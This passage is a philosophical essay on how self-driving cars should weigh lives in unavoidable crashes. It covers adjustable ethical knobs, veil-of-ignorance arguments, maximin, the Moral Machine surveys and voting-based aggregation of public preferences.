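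Those modes are enough only if it is certain who will die. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues let the knob turn continuously. Its position $x$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the passenger's life, and $1-x$ is the weight on the life of someone outside. The car picks the manoeuvre with the lower weighted risk.

Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, while staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. With the knob at 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70%, staying would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

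Contissa and colleagues also think the knob would assign legal responsibility better. A human driver who runs into several pedestrians to save his own life may escape punishment, because criminal law often excuses people who act out of necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier is in no danger, so he may not have that excuse. A passenger who sets the knob is deciding about their own life and might have it. The passenger could still owe compensation, and egoistic passengers would presumably pay more for insurance.

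Tesla already lets people adjust how its cars drive in ordinary traffic. In late 2025, its driver-assistance software offered speed profiles ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", in which the car drives faster and changes lanes more often. The choice of profile changes how much risk the car imposes on others to save its occupants time, though it doesn't set a rule for crashes.

The knob sets only how much weight passengers get relative to everyone else. The designer still decides how bad each injury is and whether to add harms up. If the passengers are safe and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues have it minimise deaths at every knob setting. An owner who thinks killing is worse than letting die cannot make the car follow that view. A manufacturer could add more settings, but it would still have to choose which moral views to offer.

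### The pedestrian has no dial

A more serious difficulty is that the people who bear much of the risk do not choose the setting. Suppose a passenger turns the knob to 0.95, giving their own life a weight of 0.95 and a pedestrian's a weight of 0.05. If swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course is certain to kill the pedestrian, the weighted expected harm is 0.095 for swerving and 0.05 for staying, so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrian. At 0.99, it would kill the pedestrian to spare the passenger a 2% risk of death.

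Bracanović compares this with ordering a pizza. The customer uses the delivery driver as a means of getting dinner, which is fine because the driver has agreed to deliver it. But nobody can presume that the driver has also agreed to let the customer's car run him over to avoid a truck.

Owners might also want to choose which strangers to save. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021) predicts that people who could program their cars to recognise demographic features would save those like themselves or, even more likely, their own families. Most people would want the law to forbid cars that spared only members of their owner's religion.

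Contissa and colleagues doubt that a setting as selfish as 0.95 would be legally acceptable, and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. But any limit is itself a mandatory weight. If a legislature capped the knob at 0.75, it would be letting a passenger count for at most three times as much as a pedestrian. Someone who thinks the two should count equally could object to that cap just as they could to a fixed formula. Personal settings therefore narrow the question the public has to settle, but don't remove it.

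### A prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous cars*, argue that personal settings would be bad even for the people who choose them. They think owners would face a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

Their example has one person in one car and two in another, with each person equally likely to be in any of the three seats. The expected number of deaths is 1 if both cars minimise harm and 1.5 if both have selfish settings. These figures would arise, for example, if the cars met on a cliff road and one had to go over the edge. If both minimised harm, the car with one occupant would drive off and one person would die. If both protected their own occupants, neither would give way and each car would be equally likely to fall, so the expected number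 of deaths would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

Gogoll and Müller call their imagined driver Johanna. She has to pick a setting before she knows whether she will be alone or with someone else. In the cliff case, her chance of dying depends on her own setting and on other people's:

| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises harm | 33% | 67% |
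| Johanna's car protects its occupants | 17% | 50% |

If everyone minimises harm, Johanna dies only when she is travelling alone, which happens a third of the time. If she alone is selfish, her car doesn't give way when she is travelling alone, so she dies in half of those cases, or a sixth of all cases. If she alone minimises harm, she always dies when travelling alone and dies half the time when she has company, because the other car doesn't give way, so her total risk is ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔.

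Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever other people do. But if everyone reasons this way, each person has a 50% chance of dying instead of 33%. Gogoll and Müller expect moral drivers to choose the selfish setting too, because someone willing to die so that two others can live may not be willing to do it for people who have set their cars never to do the same.

No driver can escape this result alone, so Gogoll and Müller want the state to impose a single rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Johanna can't know what position she will occupy in a future crash, and they think she should treat every position as equally likely. On that assumption, the rule that leads to the fewest deaths gives her the best chance of survival.

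Gogoll and Müller's argument bears on the charge of dogmatism because it does not assume that total well-being is what counts. It rests only on Johanna's wish to stay alive, which a Kantian or a Catholic may share. The argument from legitimacy depended on the claim that only utilitarian premises can justify a utilitarian formula, and that claim is false if they are right.

### Harsanyi's derivation

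The economist John Harsanyi had used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend utilitarianism as a principle for a whole society. Suppose a choice affects $N$ people, and let $U_i$ be the utility of the outcome for person $i$, meaning how good it is for them. You don't know which of these people you will be, and you have the same chance, $1/N$, of being each. A rational person in this position maximises expected utility, which is each possible utility multiplied by its probability:

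$$EU=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\,U_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}U_i$$

The right-hand side is the group's average utility. With a fixed number of people, the option with the highest average also has the highest total. So someone who cares only about themselves, but has an equal chance of being anyone in the group, will choose what a utilitarian would choose.

In the tunnel case, someone with an equal chance of being the child or the occupant has a 40% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, 27.5% if it swerves part-way and 25% if it swerves fully. Each figure is half of the two people's combined risk of death under equal weights, so the full swerve is best on both calculations.

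Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, point out that Harsanyi treats ignorance as a moral requirement, because he thinks a just choice shouldn't depend on who you happen to be, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about traffic. Gogoll and Müller's version requires less moral agreement, but it works only if people's chances really are equal.

### Leben's maximin rule

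Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, starts from a similar idea but reaches a different rule. He thinks morality developed to make self-interested creatures cooperate, and that the best moral theory is the one that does this most effectively. He bases his proposed theory on that of Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or sex.

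Rawls denied that people behind the veil of ignorance should assume an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they should protect themselves against the worst position, because they have no evidence about the odds and a bad result could ruin their whole lives. Leben draws on this reasoning for his maximin rule, under which a car chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best.

The example below shows how far this can depart from harm minimisation. The three middle columns give each person's chance of survival.

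| Manoeuvre | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.8 |

Harsanyi's chooser would send the car left, because that gives her a 67% chance of survival instead of 40%. Maximin would send it right, because the person with the lowest chance of survival then has a 20% chance instead of 10%. Going right instead of left raises Ann's chance of survival by ten percentage points and lowers Ben's and Cara's by 45 points each.

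In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Keeling objects that the rule gives too much weight to the worst-off. The objection gets stronger as the number of people increases. If ten more people had the same chances as Ben and Cara, going right would cause 5.3 extra deaths on average, and maximin would still require it for the sake of Ann's ten points.

Contissa and colleagues think Leben's rule also rests on a mistaken idea of what it is to be badly off. In their example, staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives three passers-by a 60% chance each. Maximin requires the car to swerve. But somebody equally likely to be any of the four would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and 22.5% if it stayed on course. Contissa and colleagues add that once a person is dead, it makes little difference to them whether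 their risk beforehand was 90% or 60%.

A defender of maximin can answer that chances matter in themselves. People toss a coin when only one of them can have something, and the loser has at least had a fair chance. But even if fairness requires giving Ann some chance, it is hard to see why it should require this much from everyone else.

One advantage of maximin is that it can sometimes decide a case without numerical weights. Contissa and colleagues compare a manoeuvre that is certain to leave a pedestrian paraplegic with one that is certain to leave three passers-by without the use of one leg each. If paraplegia has a weight of 0.6 and losing the use of one leg has a weight of 0.3, a car that minimises total harm paralyses the pedestrian, since the three lesser injuries add up to 0.9. A car that follows maximin injures the three passers-by, because paraplegia is worse than losing the use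 of one leg. Nearly everyone can agree on that ranking, even if they disagree about how much worse paraplegia is.

Maximin loses this advantage when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 30% chance of killing Ann, and the other is certain to give Ben a severe (MAIS 4) injury. Which of them would be worse off depends on whether that injury counts for more or less than 0.30 of a death. Published weights fall on both sides of 0.30, so maximin's choice also depends on which weight is used.

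Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational even for individuals. He argued that someone who followed it would turn down a far better job in another city because the plane there might crash. This is a good objection to using maximin in everyday life, but Rawls had proposed it only for a single choice about the basic structure of society. Their dispute is a problem for anyone who wants to derive a crash rule from self-interest alone, because people who agree to choose behind a veil of ignorance must still settle how a rational person chooses there, and reasonable people disagree about that.

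### Are the positions equally likely?

Gogoll and Müller's argument needs Johanna to have the same chance of being in any position, but real people have a fair idea of how they travel. Let $q$ be Johanna's chance of being the car's occupant in the tunnel case, and $1-q$ her chance of being the child in the road. Her overall chance of dying is then

$$q\,p_{\text{occupant}}+(1-q)\,p_{\text{child}}$$

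If she is three times as likely to be in the car as in front of it, $q$ is 0.75. Her risk is 20% if the car stays in its lane, about 21% if it swerves part-way and 37.5% if it swerves fully, so she should want it to stay. Her neighbour, who walks everywhere and has a $q$ of 0.25, faces risks of 60%, about 34% and 12.5% in the same three cases, and should want the full swerve.

Johanna prefers exactly the rule that gives the occupant triple weight. In this formula, a person's odds of being the occupant have the same effect as the weight on the occupant's life. Self-interest therefore gives Johanna and her neighbour a reason to haggle over the weight they already disagreed about, rather than leading them to a common rule.

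Drivers can also disagree about which rule to adopt. If Johanna always travels alone, harm minimisation is certain to kill her in the cliff case, while universal selfishness gives her an even chance. Someone who always has a passenger faces no risk there under harm minimisation. Solo commuters would therefore have good reason to vote against harm minimisation, or to start carrying a passenger.

Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, and they care about relatives who travel differently. This brings their interests closer together but doesn't make them the same. People without a car are more likely to encounter one as pedestrians than as passengers.

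Gogoll and Müller could ask people to set aside what they know and imagine that their chances are equal. That would turn their argument into Harsanyi's, with impartiality as a moral premise. Many citizens who reject utilitarianism could probably accept this premise, since it expresses the idea that a public rule should show equal concern for everyone. But some of them will think equal concern allows treating a careless pedestrian differently from a careful one, and the equal-chance model already assumes it doesn't.

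*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), a survey of people in Britain and Japan, suggests that personal settings might save more lives than a mandatory rule because more people would switch to self-driving cars. As an invented example, suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year. Under mandatory harm minimisation, half of them switch and deaths in their share of traffic fall by 90%, leaving 550 deaths. With personal settings, 70% switch and deaths in their share fall by 88%, leaving 384. If the real numbers were similar, a person behind Harsanyi's veil should choose personal settings.

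The survey suggests personal settings only as a first step. Once most people had switched to self-driving cars, the gain from attracting new buyers would shrink and the prisoner's dilemma would matter more. A self-interested person could therefore reasonably support personal settings at first and a mandatory rule later.

### Whose utilities?

People will find it harder to agree on one rule when crashes can injure as well as kill. If death is the only possible harm and everyone has the same chance of it, anyone who wants to live will prefer a 25% chance of dying to a 27.5% chance, however cautious or reckless they are.

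Two people can agree on the odds, care only about themselves and still want different rules, because they may disagree about how bad a severe injury is compared with death. Suppose a car must either kill one person or severely injure three others. Someone equally likely to be any of the four has a one in four chance of dying under the first option and a three in four chance of a severe injury under the second. If she considers a severe injury 0.266 times as bad as death, her expected harm is 0.25 under the first option and 0.75 × 0.266 = 0.20 under the second, so she prefers the second. If she considers it 0.338 times as bad, her expected harm under the second option is 0.75 × 0.338 = 0.2535, so she prefers the first.

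People may also differ in how they treat risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), argues that a rational person may pay more attention to the worst outcomes than the standard formula allows. Such a person might accept the likely injury to avoid the possible death even at a weight of 0.338. Others would call this too timid. We can't show that either of them is irrational from the equal-chance model alone, without a further theory of how to take risks.

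Harsanyi argued that when you imagine being another person, you should imagine having their preferences as well as their circumstances, so you use their utilities rather than your own. On this view, an injury to a concert pianist's hand counts for as much as it would matter to the pianist. That respects each victim's values, but a car can't discover them in the last second before a crash. It would also have to compare how much a hand means to the pianist with how much a foot means to a dancer, and there is no agreed way to do that.

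Even if everyone accepted Harsanyi's argument, they would have agreed only to add up people's utilities and count each person's equally. They would still need to decide how much weight to give a severe injury.

### The survival lottery

Hübner and White's more basic objection is that the same reasoning would justify killing people for their organs. In "The Survival Lottery" (1975), John Harris imagines a society that has perfected transplants and given everyone a number. Whenever two or more patients need organs and none are available, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who has it to save the patients.

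Suppose 1,000 people a year die for lack of an organ and each donor can save two of them. Killing 500 people drawn by lottery would save all 1,000, halving the number of deaths. Johanna doesn't know whether she will need an organ or have her number drawn. If she should accept harm minimisation on the road because it improves her chances, she should apparently accept the lottery too, which most people find appalling.

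Hübner and White object that Gogoll and Müller's argument ignores the difference between people involved in an impending crash and people who are not. They think a car should never save its occupants by ploughing into a roadside café, even if that would reduce the number of deaths, but that it should still minimise harm among the people already involved. Gogoll and Müller say in a footnote that someone must clarify who counts as "all people affected". Hübner and White reply that a self-interested chooser has no reason to leave bystanders out, since she might turn out to be one.

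One of two proposed ways to decide who is uninvolved in a crash draws on Philippa Foot. She thought that a doctor may give a scarce drug to five people instead of one, but may not kill a healthy patient for his organs, because the right not to be injured outranks other people's right to be helped. On this view, anyone who would be unharmed if the car did nothing is uninvolved, so the car must not swerve into an occupied lane or pavement.

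The other way to decide who counts as uninvolved comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagined a runaway tram heading for five workmen who know the track is dangerous and are paid extra for the risk. The mayor has invited a man to picnic on a side track and promised him that it is safe. Thomson thinks the mayor must not divert the tram onto the picnicker, who has a stronger claim to protection than the workmen. On this view, people are uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not chosen to enter traffic. A car might then be allowed to swerve into another vehicle's lane, but not into a café.

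Hübner and White don't choose between these views, but the choice can decide who dies. In Keeling's case of the skidding motorcyclist, Foot's distinction protects the motorcyclist if braking counts as doing nothing, since the car would hit him only if it accelerated. Thomson's protects the crowd, who are on the pavement and never entered the traffic. An engineer told only to "protect the uninvolved" would not know which rule to program.

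Gogoll and Müller could also deny that a crash is like the lottery. In Foot's original version of the trolley problem, the tram's driver must run over either one person or five, and Foot thought he should steer towards the one. He will kill somebody either way, so he is not choosing between injuring and helping. A self-driving car that is about to hit someone seems to be in the same position. Hübner and White answer that the designer is more like a bystander who can intervene. That comparison fits a crash that somebody else causes, as when the motorcyclist skids, but it is less convincing when the danger comes from the car itself, which the designer helped put on the road.

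Protection for the uninvolved is a contested value as well. Harris argued that utilitarians should welcome the survival lottery, and a utilitarian who accepts his reasoning has no reason to let five occupants die to spare one customer in a café. But Kantians can support such protection, and so can utilitarians who worry about the fear a harsher rule would cause. The rule is therefore a better candidate for Rawls's overlapping consensus than harm minimisation alone, at least in clear cases.

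Less clear cases still require weights. Suppose swerving towards the café would save five people from almost certain death and carry a 1% chance of killing one customer. An absolute ban forbids the swerve, and many people would find that excessive. If the law allowed some risk to customers, it would have to set a limit. Allowing at most one unit of risk to a bystander for every ten removed from people in the crash gives the bystander ten times the weight, and people who agree that bystanders deserve special protection may well disagree about whether ten is the right number.

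### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

Psychologists have tested whether imagining an equal chance of being anyone involved changes what people think a car should do. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) had participants do this exercise before giving their opinion on a dilemma. In the vehicle version, participants would have a one in ten chance of dying if the law made the car swerve, and a nine in ten chance if it made the car stay on course. The instructions asked them to answer this exercise "from a purely self-interested perspective".

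Participants who had done the exercise then made more utilitarian choices about vehicle policy, as well as in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real decision about which of two charities to give money to. Huang and colleagues report that the effect depends on impartial thinking, and that neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking another person's perspective can explain it.

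Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) object in *Moral Decision Making* that the instructions told participants to be selfish and that the odds made swerving the safer gamble. Participants may have chosen swerving to avoid risk rather than because they had become impartial.

Their alternative gives participants an even chance of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. If the car swerves, the passenger dies, and if it stays on course, the pedestrians die. Self-interest gives participants no reason to prefer one policy, because they have a 50% chance of dying either way. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, 2022) describes three experiments in which people who could see both perspectives no longer combined judging the utilitarian car most moral with declining to buy it. Their judgements became more utilitarian, and they became more willing to buy and ride in such a car.

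This is better evidence that people care about the number of victims, but it gives Gogoll and Müller less support than it might seem to. Their argument needs self-interest to favour harm minimisation, and the even odds were meant to prevent that. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, Harsanyi's method would give a participant a one in eleven chance of being the passenger, rather than one in two. Huang and colleagues' odds fit his method much better, but the experimenters told participants to assume equal chances. Someone who knows she is usually the passenger may still ask why she should make that assumption.

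The experiments also don't settle how selfish drivers would be if they could choose. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) discusses a study by Frank and colleagues in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Even so, most of those who took the passenger's perspective preferred to sacrifice the passenger. If owners set their cars that way, fewer of them would fall into the prisoner's dilemma than Gogoll and Müller expect, although it is much easier to choose self-sacrifice in a questionnaire than in a real car.

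## Can the weights be taken from what the public prefers?

A regulator who cannot derive the weights from people's self-interest could instead ask people what a car should do. The US Department of Transportation's injury weights are already based partly on surveys. Researchers have also asked the public directly about crashes, and one group has designed software that turns the answers into decisions. If this worked, the values would come from the people who use the roads, so engineers would not have to impose their own.

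### What people approve of and what they would buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of 182 to 451 Americans each. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the samples may not have represented the country.

In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, the number of pedestrians ranged from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but support was strong when the sacrifice would save at least five.

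Participants were much less keen to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save pedestrians. When they imagined riding with a family member, they still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them both even if it killed ten or twenty pedestrians.

People's answers about what is moral and about what they would buy imply different weights. Someone who would sacrifice one passenger to save five pedestrians gives the passenger less than five times a pedestrian's weight, while someone who wants a car to save its two occupants even if ten pedestrians die gives each occupant more than five times that weight. A regulator who wanted to copy the public's weights would first have to decide which answers reflect them.

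There is a good case for relying on answers to the moral question, since the regulator wants a rule that binds everyone. The prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller describe explains how people can sincerely support a rule and still want an exemption from it. But the participants did not want the government to impose the rule either. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether the law should enforce such sacrifices, average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the issue was very new and these attitudes might change.

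### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Each visitor judges thirteen dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two individuals or groups. The characters include children, old people, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Some pedestrians are crossing against the light. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

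They measured each preference by how much likelier participants were to spare one kind of character than its opposite. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, give the results:

| Preference | Difference in the probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking pedestrians | 0.35 |
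| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

If a young person and an old one are on opposite sides of the dilemma, a difference of 0.49 means that participants spared the young one about three times in four, not that they gave the young person three times the weight. Nearly everyone would take $20 over $19, although the two are worth almost the same. To find a weight, researchers would have to vary the number of people on each side and see how many old people participants treat as equal to one young person.

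The Moral Machine also leaves out much of the information a harm-minimising car needs. In its scenarios, every outcome is certain and somebody always dies, so the answers cannot show whether a severe injury should count for 0.266 or 0.338 of a death.

Preferences also differed between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted the countries into a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern cluster that includes many East Asian countries, and a Southern cluster of Latin America and countries with French influence. Participants in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to sparing the young. Participants in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare people of high status.

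A single worldwide set of weights would therefore subject East Asian pedestrians to a preference about age that many people around them do not share. National weights would fit better, but they would still override people in each country who disagreed. The participants were also self-selected visitors to a website. One of their strongest preferences was for sparing the young over the old, so weights based on their answers would disadvantage old people who had never used the site.

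### Turning the answers into a decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's data to automate the choice itself. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their method has four steps:

1. **Collect answers.** Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. A list of features describes each outcome, such as how many people die and how old they are.
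2. **Learn each voter's preferences.** The software looks for weights on those features that would explain the voter's answers. It can then predict how the voter would judge outcomes they have never seen.
3. **Summarise.** It combines the individual models into one model of the whole population, for instance by averaging the voters' weights.
4. **Vote.** When a car faces a dilemma, the software uses the summary model to work out how the population would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to pick one.

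The fourth step would apply only after every technical way of avoiding the harm had failed and the law had left the choice open.

In the simplest version, the model gives outcome $x$ a score $\mu_x$, found by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. People do not always answer consistently, so the model adds random noise to the scores. The chance that a voter prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $b$ is then

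$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi(\mu_a-\mu_b)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If $a$ scores 0.5 higher, it is 69%.

Suppose there are three voters, and a car must kill either two adults or one child. The invented weights below are the points each death takes off an outcome's score.

| | Adult's death | Child's death | Two adults die | One child dies | Preferred choice |
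|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Boris | 1.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | Hit the child |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 2.6 | −0.8 | −2.6 | Hit the adults |
| Average of all three | 0.8 | 1.87 | −1.6 | −1.87 | Hit the adults |

Two of the three voters would rather hit the child, but the car hits the adults, as Chloe prefers, because her weights are further apart than the other two voters'. In this model, widely spaced weights mean that a voter answers very consistently, which may or may not mean that they care more.

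Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule in the fourth step makes no difference, provided the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Suppose outcome $a$ has the highest average score in the summary model. Then any ranking that puts $a$ above some other outcome $b$ is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Under any rule that meets these conditions, $a$ therefore wins or ties for first. Most familiar rules meet them, including choosing the option with the most first places.

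This result applies only after the software has summarised the voters' preferences. In the example, the car would hit the adults under every one of those rules, because the averaging has already removed the disagreement between Chloe and the other two. Who dies therefore depends on how the designer chooses to summarise the preferences.

### When people may choose equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the Moral Machine's forced choices had produced some of the preferences it recorded. A participant who thinks a car should ignore sex cannot say so if the only options are killing the man and killing the woman.

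One study surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally. A follow-up survey of 843 Americans reworded this third option, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question.

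| | Favoured this group when forced to choose | Chose equal treatment, first wording | Chose equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children over the elderly | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people over fewer | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Most people who said that a car should save women did so only because they had to pick someone. In another survey, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

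The Moral Machine's researchers objected in their published reply that the first wording was loaded. The options to favour one group mentioned killing the other, but the option to treat both groups equally did not mention killing. One could describe the same policy as killing children and old people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. The lower figures for the second wording suggest the researchers were partly right.

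They also had their own unpublished data. After the thirteen dilemmas, visitors could see nine sliders showing the preferences the website had estimated from their answers, and move any they disagreed with. Setting a slider to the middle meant treating both groups equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding stayed strong. For sex, fitness and two other weak preferences, the most common setting was the middle. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to the middle.

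Paulo and colleagues point out that the sliders may have had a bias of their own, because people dislike contradicting answers they have just given. Even so, more than 99% of those who saw the sliders moved at least one. The voting system may also misjudge people's values, because it too infers them from about a dozen choices per person.

"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous. It could mean ignoring who the people are or choosing at random. A car that chose at random between a large group and a small one would kill the larger group half the time. Hardly anyone who saw the three options wanted a car to save fewer people, so Paulo and colleagues doubt that everyone who chose equality would accept that result.

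The evidence is fairly clear that most people want a car to save more lives, and that few want it to consider sex or fitness when a survey lets them say so. On age, the Moral Machine's sliders show a strong preference for the young, while most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment. A designer would have to choose between the two methods, and that choice could decide whether a car kills one old person or severely injures three others.

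### Which preferences should a designer discard?

In the Moral Machine survey, the preference for sparing people of high status was as strong as the preference for sparing people who obey the law. Many people think a car may reasonably consider who caused the danger, but almost nobody would defend a car that killed a homeless person to save an executive. Because the two preferences are equally strong, a designer needs a moral judgement from outside the survey to justify keeping one and dropping the other.

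Participants dropped the preference for high status when they saw it stated on the sliders, which suggests a partial answer. A designer could keep only the preferences that people still endorse on reflection. But some people endorse their prejudices even on reflection, and if they were a majority, their preferences could still produce the rule Keeling imagined, in which homeless people count for half.

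Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, note that the Moral Machine did not include race. If it had, the answers might have shown racial bias, and cars programmed to follow them would have reproduced it. Leaving race out avoids this, but Kim and colleagues argue that the omission is an ethical choice. The results then neither describe the culture accurately nor rest on an ethical principle, because nobody has evaluated the remaining preferences.

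Kim and colleagues object more generally that what a car ought to do does not follow from facts about people's preferences alone. A further premise is needed, such as "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences". They reject that premise because people often behave badly, and whole societies have condoned slavery. A defender could propose a weaker premise, that public rules should follow the preferences of the people they bind as long as the rules violate nobody's rights. That is much more plausible, but it is a contested moral principle, and someone must still say which rights people have.

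Utilitarians have their own reason to be wary of these surveys. Their formula requires a measure of how bad a death or injury is for the person who suffers it. A participant in Canada who wants a car in Brazil to spare an executive over a homeless person loses nothing if the car does the opposite. Adding up millions of onlookers' preferences is therefore different from adding up harm, even if software represents both with numbers called utilities.

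### Can a majority justify the rule to everyone else?

The philosopher John Harris criticised the Moral Machine in 2020. Paulo and colleagues quote his complaint that it needs only "ill informed, unconsidered preferences", given as if people were playing a computer game. He thinks public morality develops over a long time through history, art and personal experience, and that snap judgements are no substitute. He compares collecting them to settling whether the earth is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

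Paulo and colleagues reply that moral philosophers can be wrong, as majorities can. They cite research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no level of philosophical expertise at which the order and wording of questions stop influencing moral judgements. If nobody's intuitions are especially reliable, it is hard to see why a few experts should overrule millions of other people.

This is a better reply to Harris's charge of ignorance than to the complaint about legitimacy. Paulo and colleagues themselves say that if 70% of a population is old and votes for cars to save the old, the young have little reason to regard the result as fair. They think a majority's judgement should carry weight when it is not directed against an identifiable minority. But many of the Moral Machine's questions ask people to choose between identifiable groups, and people know whether they are young, fit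 or male.

A minority may also lose every time. In politics, people who lose one vote may win the next, but software applies the same weights in every crash. If 30% of voters think age should not matter and the summary model favours the young, the software will go against those voters in every crash where an old person and a young one are at equal risk, rather than in only 70% of them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) takes its title from this worry.

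### The counting rule is a value judgement too

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example of how much can depend on the way votes are counted. Suppose a car has five options, and the population splits evenly between two rankings:

- Half prefer X, then U, V, Y and W.
- Half prefer Y, then W, X, U and V.

With five options, a voting rule called the Borda count gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second place and so on. One voter from each half would together give X six points and Y five, so the car chooses X. Suppose U and V become impossible, perhaps because another vehicle blocks the way. With three options left, a first place earns two points and a second place one. X now gets two points and Y gets three, so the car chooses Y, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y and both are still available.

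This reversal cannot happen in the summary model, where Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the Borda count gives consistent answers whichever options are available. But the proof assumes that one smooth pattern of preferences describes the whole population. If a real population is split into two opposed camps, the software gives consistent answers by replacing their preferences with an average that may represent neither camp.

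The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is general. When there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three requirements that seem reasonable. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too; no single person should dictate the result; and the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. A designer has to give up one of these requirements, limit which preferences people may have, or ask people for more than rankings.

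Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue on these grounds that polling people cannot replace moral reasoning. Somebody must still make the moral choices about who has a say, how to record people's views and how to combine them, and polling may make those choices harder to see. Averaging models of a million voters' preferences can hide them, as can learning from human drivers.

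Baum and Slavkovik also ask which decisions a collective should make at all. The economist Amartya Sen argued that some matters belong to the individual, whatever the majority wants. His argument supports Millar's view where it is strongest, in cases where only the passenger can be hurt.

Baum and Slavkovik want the method of combining people's views to be explicit and open to challenge, but they do not conclude that designers should ignore public opinion. A regulator could meet much of their demand by publishing who voted, what they were asked and how the votes were counted, along with the weights.

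### One crash or a rule for all of them?

Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the surveys ask the wrong question. Participants decide what one car should do in one crash, but an algorithm is a policy for every crash it covers, and a choice that looks acceptable in one case may look terrible as a general rule.

Many participants would steer away from a child and hit an old person instead. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where every car follows that rule. Children can run about safely, but old people are in too much danger to go shopping. A rule that cars should swerve onto the pavement to avoid people in the road would make it safer to walk in the road. A rule that cars should hit whoever is jaywalking would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

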